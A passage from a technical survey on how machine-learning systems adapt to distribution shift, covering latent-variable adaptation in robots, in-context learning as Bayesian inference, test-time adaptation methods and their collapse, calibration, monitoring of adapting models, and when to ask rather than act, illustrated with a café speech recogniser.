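| Searches for a good z using 40,000 samples from the test conditions | 41.7 |

The estimated z gives about 80% of the improvement that the true z gives over a single way of walking. The other rows support the first two conditions. Estimating the full list of physical quantities did worse than estimating eight numbers. The search did worst because the simulated conditions changed about once a second on average, long before it found a suitable value. A latent variable therefore only has to last longer than it takes to infer. Inference took half a second for this robot and may take several sentences for a speech recogniser.

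Kumar and colleagues ran most indoor tests on the real robot five times. The robot usually carried 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training, and with plastic over its feet it crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs. With the estimator off, it rarely fell under heavy loads but mostly stood still.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai et al., 2026) extended the method to changes in the robot's own body. Its estimator takes 0.4 seconds to infer how far each joint can move and how much the trunk weighs. In separate tests, a real robot kept walking with one leg locked and with a 5 kg load, while controllers without adaptation failed. The extra weight in training had ranged up to 7 kg, so the load was a new value within the training range.

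Robots meet the conditions better than most systems because each step they take tests their estimate of z. A speech recogniser gets such feedback only if the customer complains.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models adapt to examples in a prompt although nobody gave them a latent variable. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that they learn one from ordinary text. Each document has some hidden concept θ, such as "biography that gives nationalities", which affects every sentence. A model that predicts the next word well has to infer the concept from the words so far. When a prompt contains examples of a task, the model treats the task as the concept:

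p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

This is the accent formula with a concept in place of the accent. Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". The model must continue with either a nationality or an occupation. Suppose also that in its training text, occupations follow names 100 times as often as nationalities do, but each example is 50 times as probable if the concept is nationality as it is if the concept is occupation. After two examples, the odds are 50² / 100 = 25 to 1 in favour of nationality, so the model should answer "Polish".

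The joins between examples complicate this, because ordinary biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". If such a jump is five times less probable under the nationality concept than under the occupation concept, each example favours nationality by a factor of only 10, and the odds after three examples are 10 to 1. If the jump is 100 times less probable, each new example halves the odds of the right concept. Xie and colleagues prove that in-context learning reaches the best possible accuracy with enough examples if the evidence within each example outweighs the errors from the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence for the same number of joins.

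To test the theory, they generated about 10 million words of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, or when it contained every possible word sequence without any underlying concepts. As with real models, adding examples sometimes made the answers worse at first. Roll and colleagues found the same when they gave a speech model its first example of an accent. The theory doesn't explain why larger networks learned better from prompts than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well.

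The main objection is that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, as Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Suppose a model sees ten coin flips, seven of them heads, and gives the next flip a 70% chance of heads. If it then invents the next 49 flips, and does this many times, its average prediction for the flip after those should still be 70%, because invented flips contain no new information. This is the martingale property, and any Bayesian model must have it when the order of the data doesn't matter. Llama 2, GPT-4 and other models showed this property over short invented sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

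The test rules out exact inference for data whose order doesn't matter. It is weaker evidence against the 2021 theory, because word order matters in text. A model that correctly applied what it had learned from text might look for patterns in the order of coin flips. Sensitivity to order is still a problem in practice, though. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that asks a model to fill in the missing patients in a trial. The company could get different answers depending on which patient the model fills in first.

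Transformers, the networks behind most language models, come much closer to Bayesian inference when researchers train them on simple data for which the exact Bayesian answer is known. *Universal priors* (2026) found that a trained transformer came very close to that answer under its training distribution. So the theory seems to be a good approximation for familiar tasks, and the disagreement is mostly about how well it describes large models and unfamiliar tasks.

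### Values beyond the training range

If a model adapts by Bayesian inference, a value of z that had zero probability before the evidence still has zero probability afterwards, so on a task outside the training range the model can only choose the training value that fits least badly. In the artificial-text experiment, in-context learning did fail on five concepts absent from training. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, found that transformers chose almost optimally among the families of functions in their training data but failed even on simple extrapolation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, observed that on unfamiliar tasks transformers tend to use whichever training function has the lowest error.

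Other evidence is more encouraging. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often stayed close to the Bayesian answer on shifted data. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) even reports transformers that did better than a Bayesian model could. Each task was a direction w in ten-dimensional space, and the right answer to an input x was wᵀx. The training directions all lay within some angle of a fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120°, the transformer did well only on directions like those in training. Above 120°, it did equally well on every direction, including ones 55° from any it had trained on.

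However, a range of 120° covers most of the task space. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of any given one. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the range had to reach about 135°, which includes more than 99% of directions. The transformers therefore learned a general method only after training on nearly the whole space of tasks, although those trained within 45°, less than 1% of directions, already showed some ability outside their range. With few examples in the prompt, the narrowly trained transformers beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on familiar tasks.

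Walking robots may need retraining when conditions are far outside the training range. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that controllers that infer a latent vector from recent movement struggle to identify the physical conditions when a disturbance is severe. Their controller also infers such a vector, but they then collect a limited batch of real movement data in the new conditions, use it to correct a learned model of the robot's physics, and retrain the controller inside that model. They tested this on a real two-legged robot, with a load of up to 80% of its own weight and on an oiled surface, and report that its adaptation was competitive with conventional methods. The earlier four-legged robot coped with oil without retraining, but its simulated training had included very slippery ground.

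A system may not detect that an input is outside its range, because it can be confident about the latent variable z even when no value of z fits. Suppose a recogniser allows for only American and New Zealand accents, starts with the two equally likely, and receives a call from a Glaswegian. Each of the caller's sounds has a probability of 2% under the American accent and 1% under the New Zealand one. After 20 such sounds, the odds are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of American, although neither accent fits. The poor fit shows in the low probability of each sound, which is 2% at best, compared with perhaps 30% for a typical training speaker. A system that adapts through a latent variable therefore still needs a separate measure of how well the best value fits.

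### Causes that look alike

Different causes can have the same effect on the inputs. For example, a heavy load and weak motors both make a robot's joints lag behind their commands. Kumar and colleagues argue that this needn't matter, because z only has to lead to the right action, not identify the cause. If the robot should push harder in both cases, it can use the same z for both. This may be one reason eight numbers worked better than a full list of physical quantities.

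The cause of a shift matters when different causes need different responses. A recording could be muffled by a blanket over the microphone or by a customer's mask, and boosting the high frequencies might help with both. But a customer's "fifty" with a faint "n" at the end could be a careless "fifteen" or the start of "fifty nice big coffees", and the café needs to know which.

More data helps resolve an ambiguous input only if its possible causes have different effects elsewhere in the data. The network that misclassified an "a" as a "2" could correct the error because the batch of 50 contained both characters in the same handwriting. With a batch of only ambiguous marks, it could not have reliably distinguished the two.

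### A new word mistaken for an accent

The worst failures occur when no value of z is right but one seems to fit. Suppose a café starts selling matcha, a green tea, and the word was not in its speech recogniser's training data. The training data did include "mocha", which most customers pronounce with a "k" sound. About 5% of customers learned "mocha" from menus and pronounce its "ch" as in "church". In this example, z indicates whether a customer pronounces "mocha" that way.

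A customer with an ordinary accent orders a matcha. If the customer had wanted a mocha, this sound would have a probability of 40% with the habit and 0.1% without it. The recogniser therefore calculates

p(sound | mocha) = 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 2.1%

The probability that the customer has the habit rises from 5% to 0.02 / 0.02095 = 95%. If the same customer orders another matcha, the probability that they would make this sound when saying "mocha" is now 38%.

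Suppose the café has also set an alarm for unfamiliar words, which goes off when the sound has a probability below 1% under the known word that fits it best.

| Probability of the sound if the word is "mocha" | No adaptation | Adapts to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| First "matcha" | 0.1%, alarm | 2.1%, no alarm |
| Second "matcha" | 0.1%, alarm | 38%, no alarm |

The recogniser that doesn't adapt also gets the order wrong, but its alarm goes off. Adaptation turns the evidence of a new word into evidence of an accent, and the mistake then looks more normal each time the customer repeats the word. (These numbers are invented. A recogniser that builds words from fragments could in principle spell "matcha", but if its training text never contained the word, that spelling would probably get a very low score.)

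Adding an "unknown word" option wouldn't necessarily solve this. Suppose 3% of orders contain an unknown word and 10% contain "mocha". An unknown word could sound like almost anything, so the option might give this sound a probability of only 0.01%. The system would then compare 0.03 × 0.0001 with 0.1 × 0.021 and favor "mocha" by about 700 to 1.

A better test is whether the supposed accent also appears in other words where we would expect it. If the customer orders a mocha and a matcha together and pronounces "mocha" with a "k", the habit becomes very unlikely. Suppose people without the habit pronounce "mocha" that way 90% of the time and people with the habit do so 1% of the time. The probability of the habit then falls from 5% to 0.06%, which lowers the probability of the "matcha" sound to 0.12% and sets off the alarm.

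The café can also compare customers. If the recogniser transcribes 40 orders in a day as "mocha", about two should have the "ch" sound. If 20 do, the menu has probably changed. The same change in one word across many customers suggests a new word rather than an accent, which would change many of a single customer's words. A system that stores only a separate z for each customer discards this evidence.

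A new goal causes the same problem for a robot. Kumar and colleagues rewarded their robot for moving forward at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalised wasted effort and rough movement. The latent variable changes only how the robot walks, so the robot would keep walking when it should stop, much as the CoinRun agent kept jumping skilfully past the coin. If a small child climbed onto the robot's back and then wanted to get off, the estimator might correctly register the extra load, and the robot would adjust its stride and keep going.

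## Updating a model on the inputs it meets

A speech recogniser installed in a café can keep learning even if nobody corrects its transcripts. Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled inputs to change a model's parameters or internal statistics during use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that range from changing only the normalisation layers or a prompt to changing every weight in the network. While a latent variable can only select among responses that the model learned in training, test-time adaptation can move the model to settings that no training speaker required. It might therefore cope with a shift outside the training range, but nothing in training guarantees that the new settings will work well.

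### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The simplest version leaves the weights alone. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x:

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

The network learns γ and β in training. The feature's mean and standard deviation, μ and σ, normally stay at their training values when the model is in use. Suppose a feature in a sound classifier had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in quiet rooms, and café noise adds 3 to every value. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the noise raises one clip's value from 2.5 to 5.5 and its output from 0.5 to 3.5. If the engineer recomputes μ from a batch of café clips, it rises from 2 to 5, which corrects for the exact size of the shift without a separate measurement and returns the clip's output to 0.5.

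A mean calculated from a few clips is unreliable, so the engineer can blend it with the training mean, using the formula from MAP speaker adaptation. If the training mean is 2 and counts as much as 16 clips, and a batch of 8 clips has a mean of 5, the blended mean is 3, a third of the way from 2 to 5.

Recomputing the statistics assumes that the batch differs from the training data only in the noise. If everyone in the batch says "stop", the layer also subtracts part of what distinguishes "stop" from other words.

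### Entropy minimisation

Tent, a method from 2021 on which much later work builds, also updates γ and β. It adjusts them to reduce the entropy of the model's prediction, which is

E(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. On familiar data, a model's answers are usually correct when entropy is low, and Tent relies on this remaining roughly true after the shift.

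Suppose a recogniser chooses between "stop" and "top". It gives "stop" the probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a score. The only adjustable parameter is β, which is added to s. The slope of the entropy with respect to β is then −s · p(1 − p), so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds s · p(1 − p) to β.

If the recogniser gives "stop" a probability of 70%, then s = 0.85 and the step is 0.85 × 0.21 = 0.18, which raises the probability of "stop" to 74%. The formula contains no label, so the update is the same whether the customer said "stop" or "top". It makes the recogniser more confident in the right answer if the customer said "stop", but lowers the probability of the right answer from 30% to 26% if the customer said "top".

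The change also affects the next customer. Suppose the old recogniser would have given the next recording a 48% chance of being "stop" and printed "top". Adding 0.18 to the score raises this chance to 52%, so the recogniser now prints "stop". Enough of these updates can make it print "stop" for every recording. If it does so with complete confidence, its entropy is zero, the best possible value.

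The step is zero at a probability of 50% and largest at about 82%. In this example, Tent therefore learns most from answers the recogniser is already fairly confident about, which helps only if most of those answers are right.

### Collapse to a single answer

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *Adapt in the Wild* using ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, using photographs with added Gaussian noise. Tent worked well at level 3, but at level 5 the network ended up putting nearly every image into the same category. The gradients grew sharply as the collapse began, then shrank almost to zero because a collapsed network has almost no entropy left to reduce.

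They also mixed all 15 kinds of damage into one long stream. SAR and SAR² in the table are their own methods.

| Accuracy on mixed damage, % | ResNet-50, level 3 | ResNet-50, level 5 | Vision transformer, level 3 | Vision transformer, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.0 | 30.6 | 53.8 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 33.1 | 13.4 | 70.2 | 16.5 |
| SAR | 57.4 | 38.3 | 70.7 | 57.1 |
| SAR² | 59.8 | 43.3 | 72.9 | 61.2 |

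Tent raised the vision transformer's score by 16 points at level 3 and lowered it by 13 at level 5. A yes-or-no alarm that switched Tent on for any unfamiliar input would have produced both the gain and the loss.

Both networks in the table use normalisation layers that calculate their statistics from one image at a time. Networks with batch normalisation are more fragile. When images at level 5 arrived sorted by category, Tent lowered the accuracy of a batch-normalised ResNet-50 from 18.0% to 2.1%. When they arrived one at a time, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories.

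SAR mainly protects itself by skipping images whose entropy is above 40% of the maximum. On the strongest Gaussian noise, only about 12,700 of 50,000 images contributed to its updates. SAR also steers the weights towards regions where small changes barely affect the entropy, so that one bad update does less harm. Finally, it keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original weights if the average falls abnormally low, because a collapsed network is unnaturally confident. It did this only three times across all the experiments.

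A more cautious option is to restore the weights after every image, so that errors can't accumulate. MEMO, an older method, does this after adapting to 64 altered copies of each image. It took over 15 hours to process images that Tent handled in under two minutes, and it raised the vision transformer's accuracy at level 5 to only 39.1%.

SAR² penalizes two signs of collapse in the network's features. The first is redundancy, which is high when many features carry the same information. The second, which Niu and colleagues call inequity, is high when the network assigns the average of all categories' features to a particular category, rather than giving every category equal probability as a healthy network should. Both measures were higher on more severe damage even before adaptation began, and inequity grew faster and faster early in the run that later collapsed. They could therefore indicate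 how risky a shift is for this kind of learning, although SAR² uses them as penalties with fixed weights rather than to set the size of the update.

The drop in accuracy caused by a shift does not reliably predict whether Tent will help. In the stream sorted by category, frost and zoom blur at level 5 reduced the vision transformer's accuracy to 26% and 27%. Tent then lowered accuracy on frost to 12% but raised it on zoom blur to 52%. Gaussian noise did more damage than either, reducing accuracy to 9%, yet Tent raised it to 33%. A rule that based the size of the update only on the expected error rate would have made updates of nearly the same size for frost and zoom blur.

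### Adapting a speech recogniser one recording at a time

Speech recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 use layer normalisation, so they have no batch statistics to recompute. Each new recording may also have a different speaker. SUTA (2022) therefore adapts to one recording at a time. For each short frame of audio, the recogniser gives probabilities for the letters and for a "blank" symbol for when no letter fits. SUTA reduces the entropy of these probabilities by updating the normalisation layers and the early layers that process sound. It also softens the probabilities and penalises confusion between symbols. After transcribing the recording, it restores the original weights.

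Resetting the recogniser after each recording discards anything it learned about the room. CSUTA, a continual version of SUTA, carries its updates over to the next recording. DSUTA, a dynamic version, also carries knowledge over, using one copy of the model that changes quickly and another that changes slowly.

E-BATS avoids gradients altogether, which saves memory. Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *E-BATS*, found that noise and other acoustic changes mostly moved the average of the recogniser's early features, by up to 7.8 times as much as they changed the spread. They reasoned that adding the same vector to every frame might undo most of the shift. E-BATS looks for this vector in four steps:

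1. Before deployment, store the average activations for clean speech at each layer, both overall and for each symbol.
2. For a new recording, draw 50 candidate vectors from a bell curve and run the recogniser with each.
3. Score the candidates, move the bell curve towards the best ones, and repeat until the score stops improving.
4. Transcribe the recording with the best vector, and start the next search from a mixture of the old and new bell curves.

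The score to be minimised is

L = L_entropy + 2 · L_recording + c · L_symbol

The second term is the squared distance between the recording's average activations and the stored averages. The third term compares the activations for each symbol, using the recogniser's predictions of which symbol each frame contains.

The distance term limits the harm that minimising entropy can do, since a model can easily reduce entropy by outputting blanks everywhere. In one test on recordings from several noisy places, with no adaptation carried over between recordings, the original recogniser had a WER of 34.2%. Minimising entropy alone raised it to 49.6%, while adding the distance term lowered it to 25.5%.

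Dong and colleagues compared the methods on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser fine-tuned on audiobooks. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in the "light" row and 0.02 in the "heavy" row. The noisy places were a bus, a café, a pedestrian area and a street junction.

| WER, % | No adaptation | SUTA | CSUTA | DSUTA | E-BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, no added noise | 8.6 | 7.3 | 13.1 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
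| Audiobooks, light noise | 13.9 | 10.9 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Audiobooks, heavy noise | 54.5 | 34.1 | 37.0 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Noisy places, one at a time | 34.2 | 26.8 | 26.5 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Noisy places, mixed | 34.2 | 26.8 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 24.3 |
| TED talks | 13.2 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Common Voice | 36.8 | 31.5 | 135.0 | 36.1 | 30.6 |

In the audiobook tests, adaptation helped more as the noise grew. E-BATS removed about a tenth of the errors when no noise was added, a quarter in light noise and more than half in heavy noise. So these methods can work even under a large shift. In heavy noise, the original recogniser still transcribed enough speech correctly for the updates to work.

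The last two rows mix accents with other differences, such as microphones and topics, so they don't show how well the methods handle accents alone. Common Voice, with its many speakers and devices, is the hardest test for methods that carry their changes forward. CSUTA's WER on it reached 135%.

The gains were smaller on HuBERT, a larger recogniser. E-BATS lowered the word error rate in heavy noise from 12.8% to 9.5%, but raised it on TED talks from 9.1% to 9.3%. SUTA did better on both, with 9.2% in heavy noise and 8.2% on TED talks. E-BATS uses much less memory than the gradient-based methods, but its repeated search adds a delay, which matters when a customer is waiting at the counter.

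### Whether the update should depend on the size of the shift

The audiobook results suggest that measuring the noise to choose between SUTA and DSUTA would help only a little. SUTA was better at low noise levels, but DSUTA overtook it just below a standard deviation of 0.01. Across the five noise levels tested, SUTA's average WER was 18.6% and DSUTA's was 16.4%. A system that knew the true noise level and always picked the better of the two would have averaged 15.9%, half a point better than always using DSUTA. E-BATS averaged 15.6% without switching between methods.

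E-BATS does contain one setting that depends on an estimated distance. The weight c on the symbol term is

c = 2 − (L_entropy + L_recording) / 5

The weight c is 1.8 when the two losses add up to 1, and 1.2 when they add up to 4. It falls as the shift grows because the recogniser's guesses about symbols become less trustworthy, so E-BATS relies on them less when calculating its correction. The correction, a vector added to the features, can still be as large as the shift requires.

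The direct evidence for varying c is weak. Adding the symbol term lowered the WER from 24.3% to 24.0% when the noisy places came one at a time, and from 25.5% to 25.4% when they were mixed and the system had no memory between recordings. Both results compare using the term with leaving it out, rather than with giving it a fixed weight, so they don't show that varying the weight helps.

How much the system retains from earlier searches matters more. On recordings from a mix of noisy places, starting each search from scratch gave a word error rate (WER) of 26.5%, continuing directly from the previous search gave 25.4%, and mixing the old and new search settings gave 24.3%. The mix was fixed in advance at 10% new and 90% old, so after a sudden move from a quiet office to a bus, the settings would take several recordings to adapt fully. In principle, the system could raise the share of new settings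 when it detects a change, but a false detection would discard useful settings.

### Confident mistakes

Filters and confidence weights work only if the model is more likely to be right when it is more confident. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, found a case where it wasn't. They added Gaussian noise to audiobook recordings, ran them through Whisper-Tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, and selected the 100 recordings with the highest confidence, which an entropy filter would have kept. The WER on these was 83.6%, higher than on the full set. SUTA raised it to 122.4% by making the recogniser even more confident in its mistakes.

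Adaptation can also damage calibration even when the shift stays the same. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise and found that the calibration error tripled between the start and the end of the stream. A system that predicted its error rate from confidence would therefore predict a lower error rate the longer it adapted, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

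They then varied the severity of the damage and calculated the calibration error separately for right and wrong answers. For right answers, this error is the gap between confidence and 100%, and for wrong answers it is the confidence itself. The error rose with severity in both groups, so Tent's right answers became less confident and its wrong answers more confident. The signal that Tent learns from therefore got worse as the need for adaptation grew. This is the basic difficulty with learning from one's own predictions, although the speech results show that the signal can remain useful under quite heavy noise.

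Nam and colleagues propose SICL as a replacement for the model's own confidence. SICL alters the contrast and other style properties of an image's early features in 20 random ways and counts how often the prediction stays the same. A collapsed network would pass this test because it always gives the same answer, so SICL also scrambles the image's content and lowers the confidence if the prediction still stays the same. If 18 of 20 predictions stay the same after the style changes and 4 of 20 after the scrambling, the confidence is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 72%.

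SICL's calibration error was 6.4% when Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to the most severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, compared with 22.7% for a standard correction fitted to undamaged images. Across all the datasets, networks and adaptation methods tested, SICL's error averaged 13 percentage points lower than that of the other calibration methods. Better calibration makes the model's reported confidence more useful, but it doesn't undo a bad update.

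### Learning from a second model's judgement

Fang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by taking the learning signal from another model. Their method adds a few adjustable vectors to Whisper-Tiny's decoder, the part that writes the text, and samples four transcripts. CLAP, a model that compares audio with text, scores how well each transcript matches the recording. The method then makes transcripts with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. Finally, it transcribes the recording again and restores the original weights.

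For example, if "a flat white" scores 0.34, "a flat wide" scores 0.26 and two other transcripts each score 0.30, the average is 0.30. The update favours "a flat white", even if Whisper-Tiny was originally more confident in "a flat wide".

The researchers tested noise and accent separately. The noise tests used audiobooks with eight everyday noises, including typing and other people's voices, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The accent tests used L2-Arctic recordings of non-native speakers. SGEM, another entropy-based method, uses the whole transcript at once.

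| WER of Whisper-Tiny, % | No adaptation | SUTA | SGEM | Audio-text reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight noises, average | 32.7 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 28.6 |
| Background voices | 36.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 | 31.4 |
| Six accents, average | 32.1 | 32.6 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| Korean speakers | 13.4 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| Arabic speakers | 32.7 | 35.9 | 35.2 | 22.9 |
| Vietnamese speakers | 61.2 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 53.8 |

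The reward's average benefit was about four points for both noise and accents. Within the accent tests, the benefit was largest for groups with many errors and absent for Korean speakers, who had the fewest. SUTA slightly raised the average error on accents, but it was designed for recognisers like wav2vec 2.0, so the comparison may be unfair.

On the 100 most confident recordings, the reward lowered the WER from 83.6% to 45.2%. This is the best evidence that an outside signal can correct confident mistakes. But CLAP's scores are only a rough guide, since their rank correlation with WER was just −0.43. An accent that is unfamiliar to Whisper may also be unfamiliar to CLAP. Using a large language model as the judge instead gave slightly fewer errors but took over four seconds per recording, compared with half a second for CLAP.

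A better recogniser can make test-time adaptation less important. Phi-4, which is far larger than Whisper-Tiny, had a word error rate of 6.5% on L2-Arctic speakers without adaptation. Test-time adaptation therefore seems most useful for small recognisers that have to run on cheap devices.

### Inputs that teach the wrong lesson

An adapting model also learns from inputs that it should ignore. When handwritten digits appear in a stream of damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, none of the network's categories is correct, but an entropy update still pushes the network towards one of them. SoTTA, a method designed for such streams, ordinarily filters inputs by confidence. When Nam and colleagues replaced that filter with one based on SICL, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.4%.

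If a café's recogniser carries its updates from one customer to the next, someone could also deliberately play it recordings chosen to make it worse for later customers. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights, because the system changes them itself. Restoring the original weights after each recording stops the damage from building up, but the system then has to adapt to the room again for every customer. Keeping separate updates for each customer limits the damage to the attacker's own account, as long as the system can tell customers apart.

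### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, accept that adaptation will sometimes fail and try to detect when it has. Their monitor compares the model's average error since deployment with the original model's error on familiar data. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the deployment error exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The estimates allow for repeated checking, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the engineer sets in advance.

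In deployment there are no labels, so the monitor uses low confidence as a substitute for errors. Call an answer "unsure" if its confidence is below some threshold. Then, by simple counting,

P(wrong) = P(unsure) − P(unsure and right) + P(sure and wrong)

Only the first term on the right can be measured in deployment. The monitor replaces the second with its value on labelled familiar data and drops the third. This gives a valid lower limit on the error rate if, on average over time,

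P(unsure and right) ≤ P₀(unsure and right) + P(sure and wrong)

where P₀ refers to the familiar data.

Suppose 5% of a speech recogniser's answers in a quiet room were low-confidence but correct, and 40% of its answers in a café are low-confidence. The monitor subtracts the first figure from the second, which gives a café error rate of at least 35%. If the error rate in the quiet room was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the monitor will raise an alarm once it has enough recordings.

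The assumption fails if the recogniser becomes less confident without making more mistakes. With a new accent, it might have low confidence on 40% of the commands and still get them all right, so the alarm would be false. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so confident mistakes can go undetected. If half of the answers are confident but wrong and only 12% have low confidence, the assumption holds, but the lower limit is 7%, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

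The monitor has some protection against collapse. After each update, it runs the adapted model on the labelled familiar data again and chooses the threshold that now best separates right answers from wrong ones. A recogniser that has collapsed to "stop" should also be wrong about most of the familiar recordings, so the new threshold should mark even very confident answers as suspect. This doesn't help if the recogniser still works in the quiet room and makes confident mistakes only in the café.

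Schirmer and colleagues report that the monitor reliably detected unacceptable increases in error, without false alarms, across a range of datasets, kinds of shift and adaptation methods. They worked with classification, so a café would have to count each order as either right or wrong, and the method needs access to labelled familiar data after deployment. It also reacts slowly to late failures, because it averages error over the whole time since deployment. If a recogniser handles 10,000 orders with an error rate of 10% and then starts getting every order wrong, its average error passes 15% only after another 589 orders, even if the monitor detects every mistake.

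## Choosing a response to the estimated shift

Suppose monitoring shows that a café's recogniser now gets one order in ten wrong. That estimate alone doesn't settle what the system should do with the next order. Its options, from mild to drastic, include these:

1. Widen the stated uncertainty, for example by displaying "fifteen or fifty coffees" instead of "fifteen coffees".
2. Adapt to the speaker or the room.
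3. Gather more information, for example by switching to a closer microphone.
4. Ask a person, either the customer or a barista.
5. Act conservatively, for example by making one coffee while the number is still in doubt.
6. Stop taking voice orders and send customers to the till.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were especially interested in systems that respond by gathering information. In their examples, a robot that can't understand someone in a noisy room moves closer to the speaker, and one that struggles with accented speech practises listening to it. An agent that is unsure about a dangerous chemical reaction first tries it in a controlled environment. They thought researchers had mostly ignored such behaviour, perhaps because popular test environments were too simple to require it.

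They also saw problems with asking people. When the output is as complex as a transcript, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time to wait for the answer. The system also needs something safe to do while it waits.

### When to ask instead of acting

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of asking a question. Acting costs pL on average and asking costs c. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the resulting rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. The system should therefore act only if

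pL < c, or equivalently p < c / L

If a wrong coffee order does 100 units of harm and asking a question does 5, the system should act without asking only when the chance of error is below 5%. If a mistake does 1,000 units of harm, because the command would switch off a fridge full of vaccines, the limit drops to 0.5%. At a 2% chance of error, the system should therefore place the coffee order but ask before switching off the fridge.

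Distance from the training data affects this calculation only through p, the probability of error. A Glaswegian's command to switch off a lamp may be far from the training data and have a 4% chance of error, but if a mistake means a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.4. An American's command to switch off the fridge may be close to the training data and have a 1% chance of error, but if a mistake means a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10. If asking a question means a loss of 5, the system should ask only the American, because only that command has an expected loss above 5.

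The same reasoning works for more than two responses. If response r costs cᵣ and leaves an error probability of pᵣ, the best response is the one with the lowest

cᵣ + pᵣL

Suppose a closer microphone costs 2 and halves the chance of error, asking the customer to repeat the order costs 5 and leaves a tenth of it, and fetching a barista costs 20 and leaves none. (All of these numbers are invented.)

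| Chance of error, cost of a mistake | Act at once | Closer microphone | Ask to repeat | Fetch barista | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 100 | 3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 20 | Act |
| 6%, 100 | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 20 | Microphone |
| 20%, 100 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 20 | Ask |
| 3%, 1,000 | 30 | 17 | 8 | 20 | Ask |
| 20%, 1,000 | 200 | 102 | 25 | 20 | Barista |

The best response gets more drastic as the chance of error rises, and adapting in proportion to the shift should achieve this. But the best response also gets more drastic when the stakes rise, even if the shift stays the same.

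*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. In a café, the system could require more confidence for "fifty" than for "latte" if the recogniser tends to be overconfident about numbers. If an overconfident recogniser estimates a 3% chance of error in heavy noise when the true chance is 20%, the system acts with an expected loss of 20 when it could have asked for a loss of 5.

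High stakes also make p harder to check. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%, an engineer needs 59 test orders in a row without a mistake. For 0.5%, it takes 598. These orders have to come from deployment, where labels are scarce.

Crude rejection rules can still help. *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested four systems, including a speech recogniser and a dialogue system, on artificially corrupted inputs. It combined scores for unfamiliarity and uncertainty in five simple ways. Rejecting the inputs that looked risky improved performance on the corrupted data by up to 38%. A café would have to weigh such a gain against the work of handling the rejected orders. The study also found that some modules' scores had little to do with errors in the final output, so a high score in one part of an ordering system may not be a good reason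 to bother the customer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to widen the stated uncertainty by the right amount. It outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a café's ordering system, it could work like this:

1. Take 99 orders with known right answers that the recogniser didn't train on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the right answer.
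2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7.
3. For a new order, output every answer whose score would be at most 0.7, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

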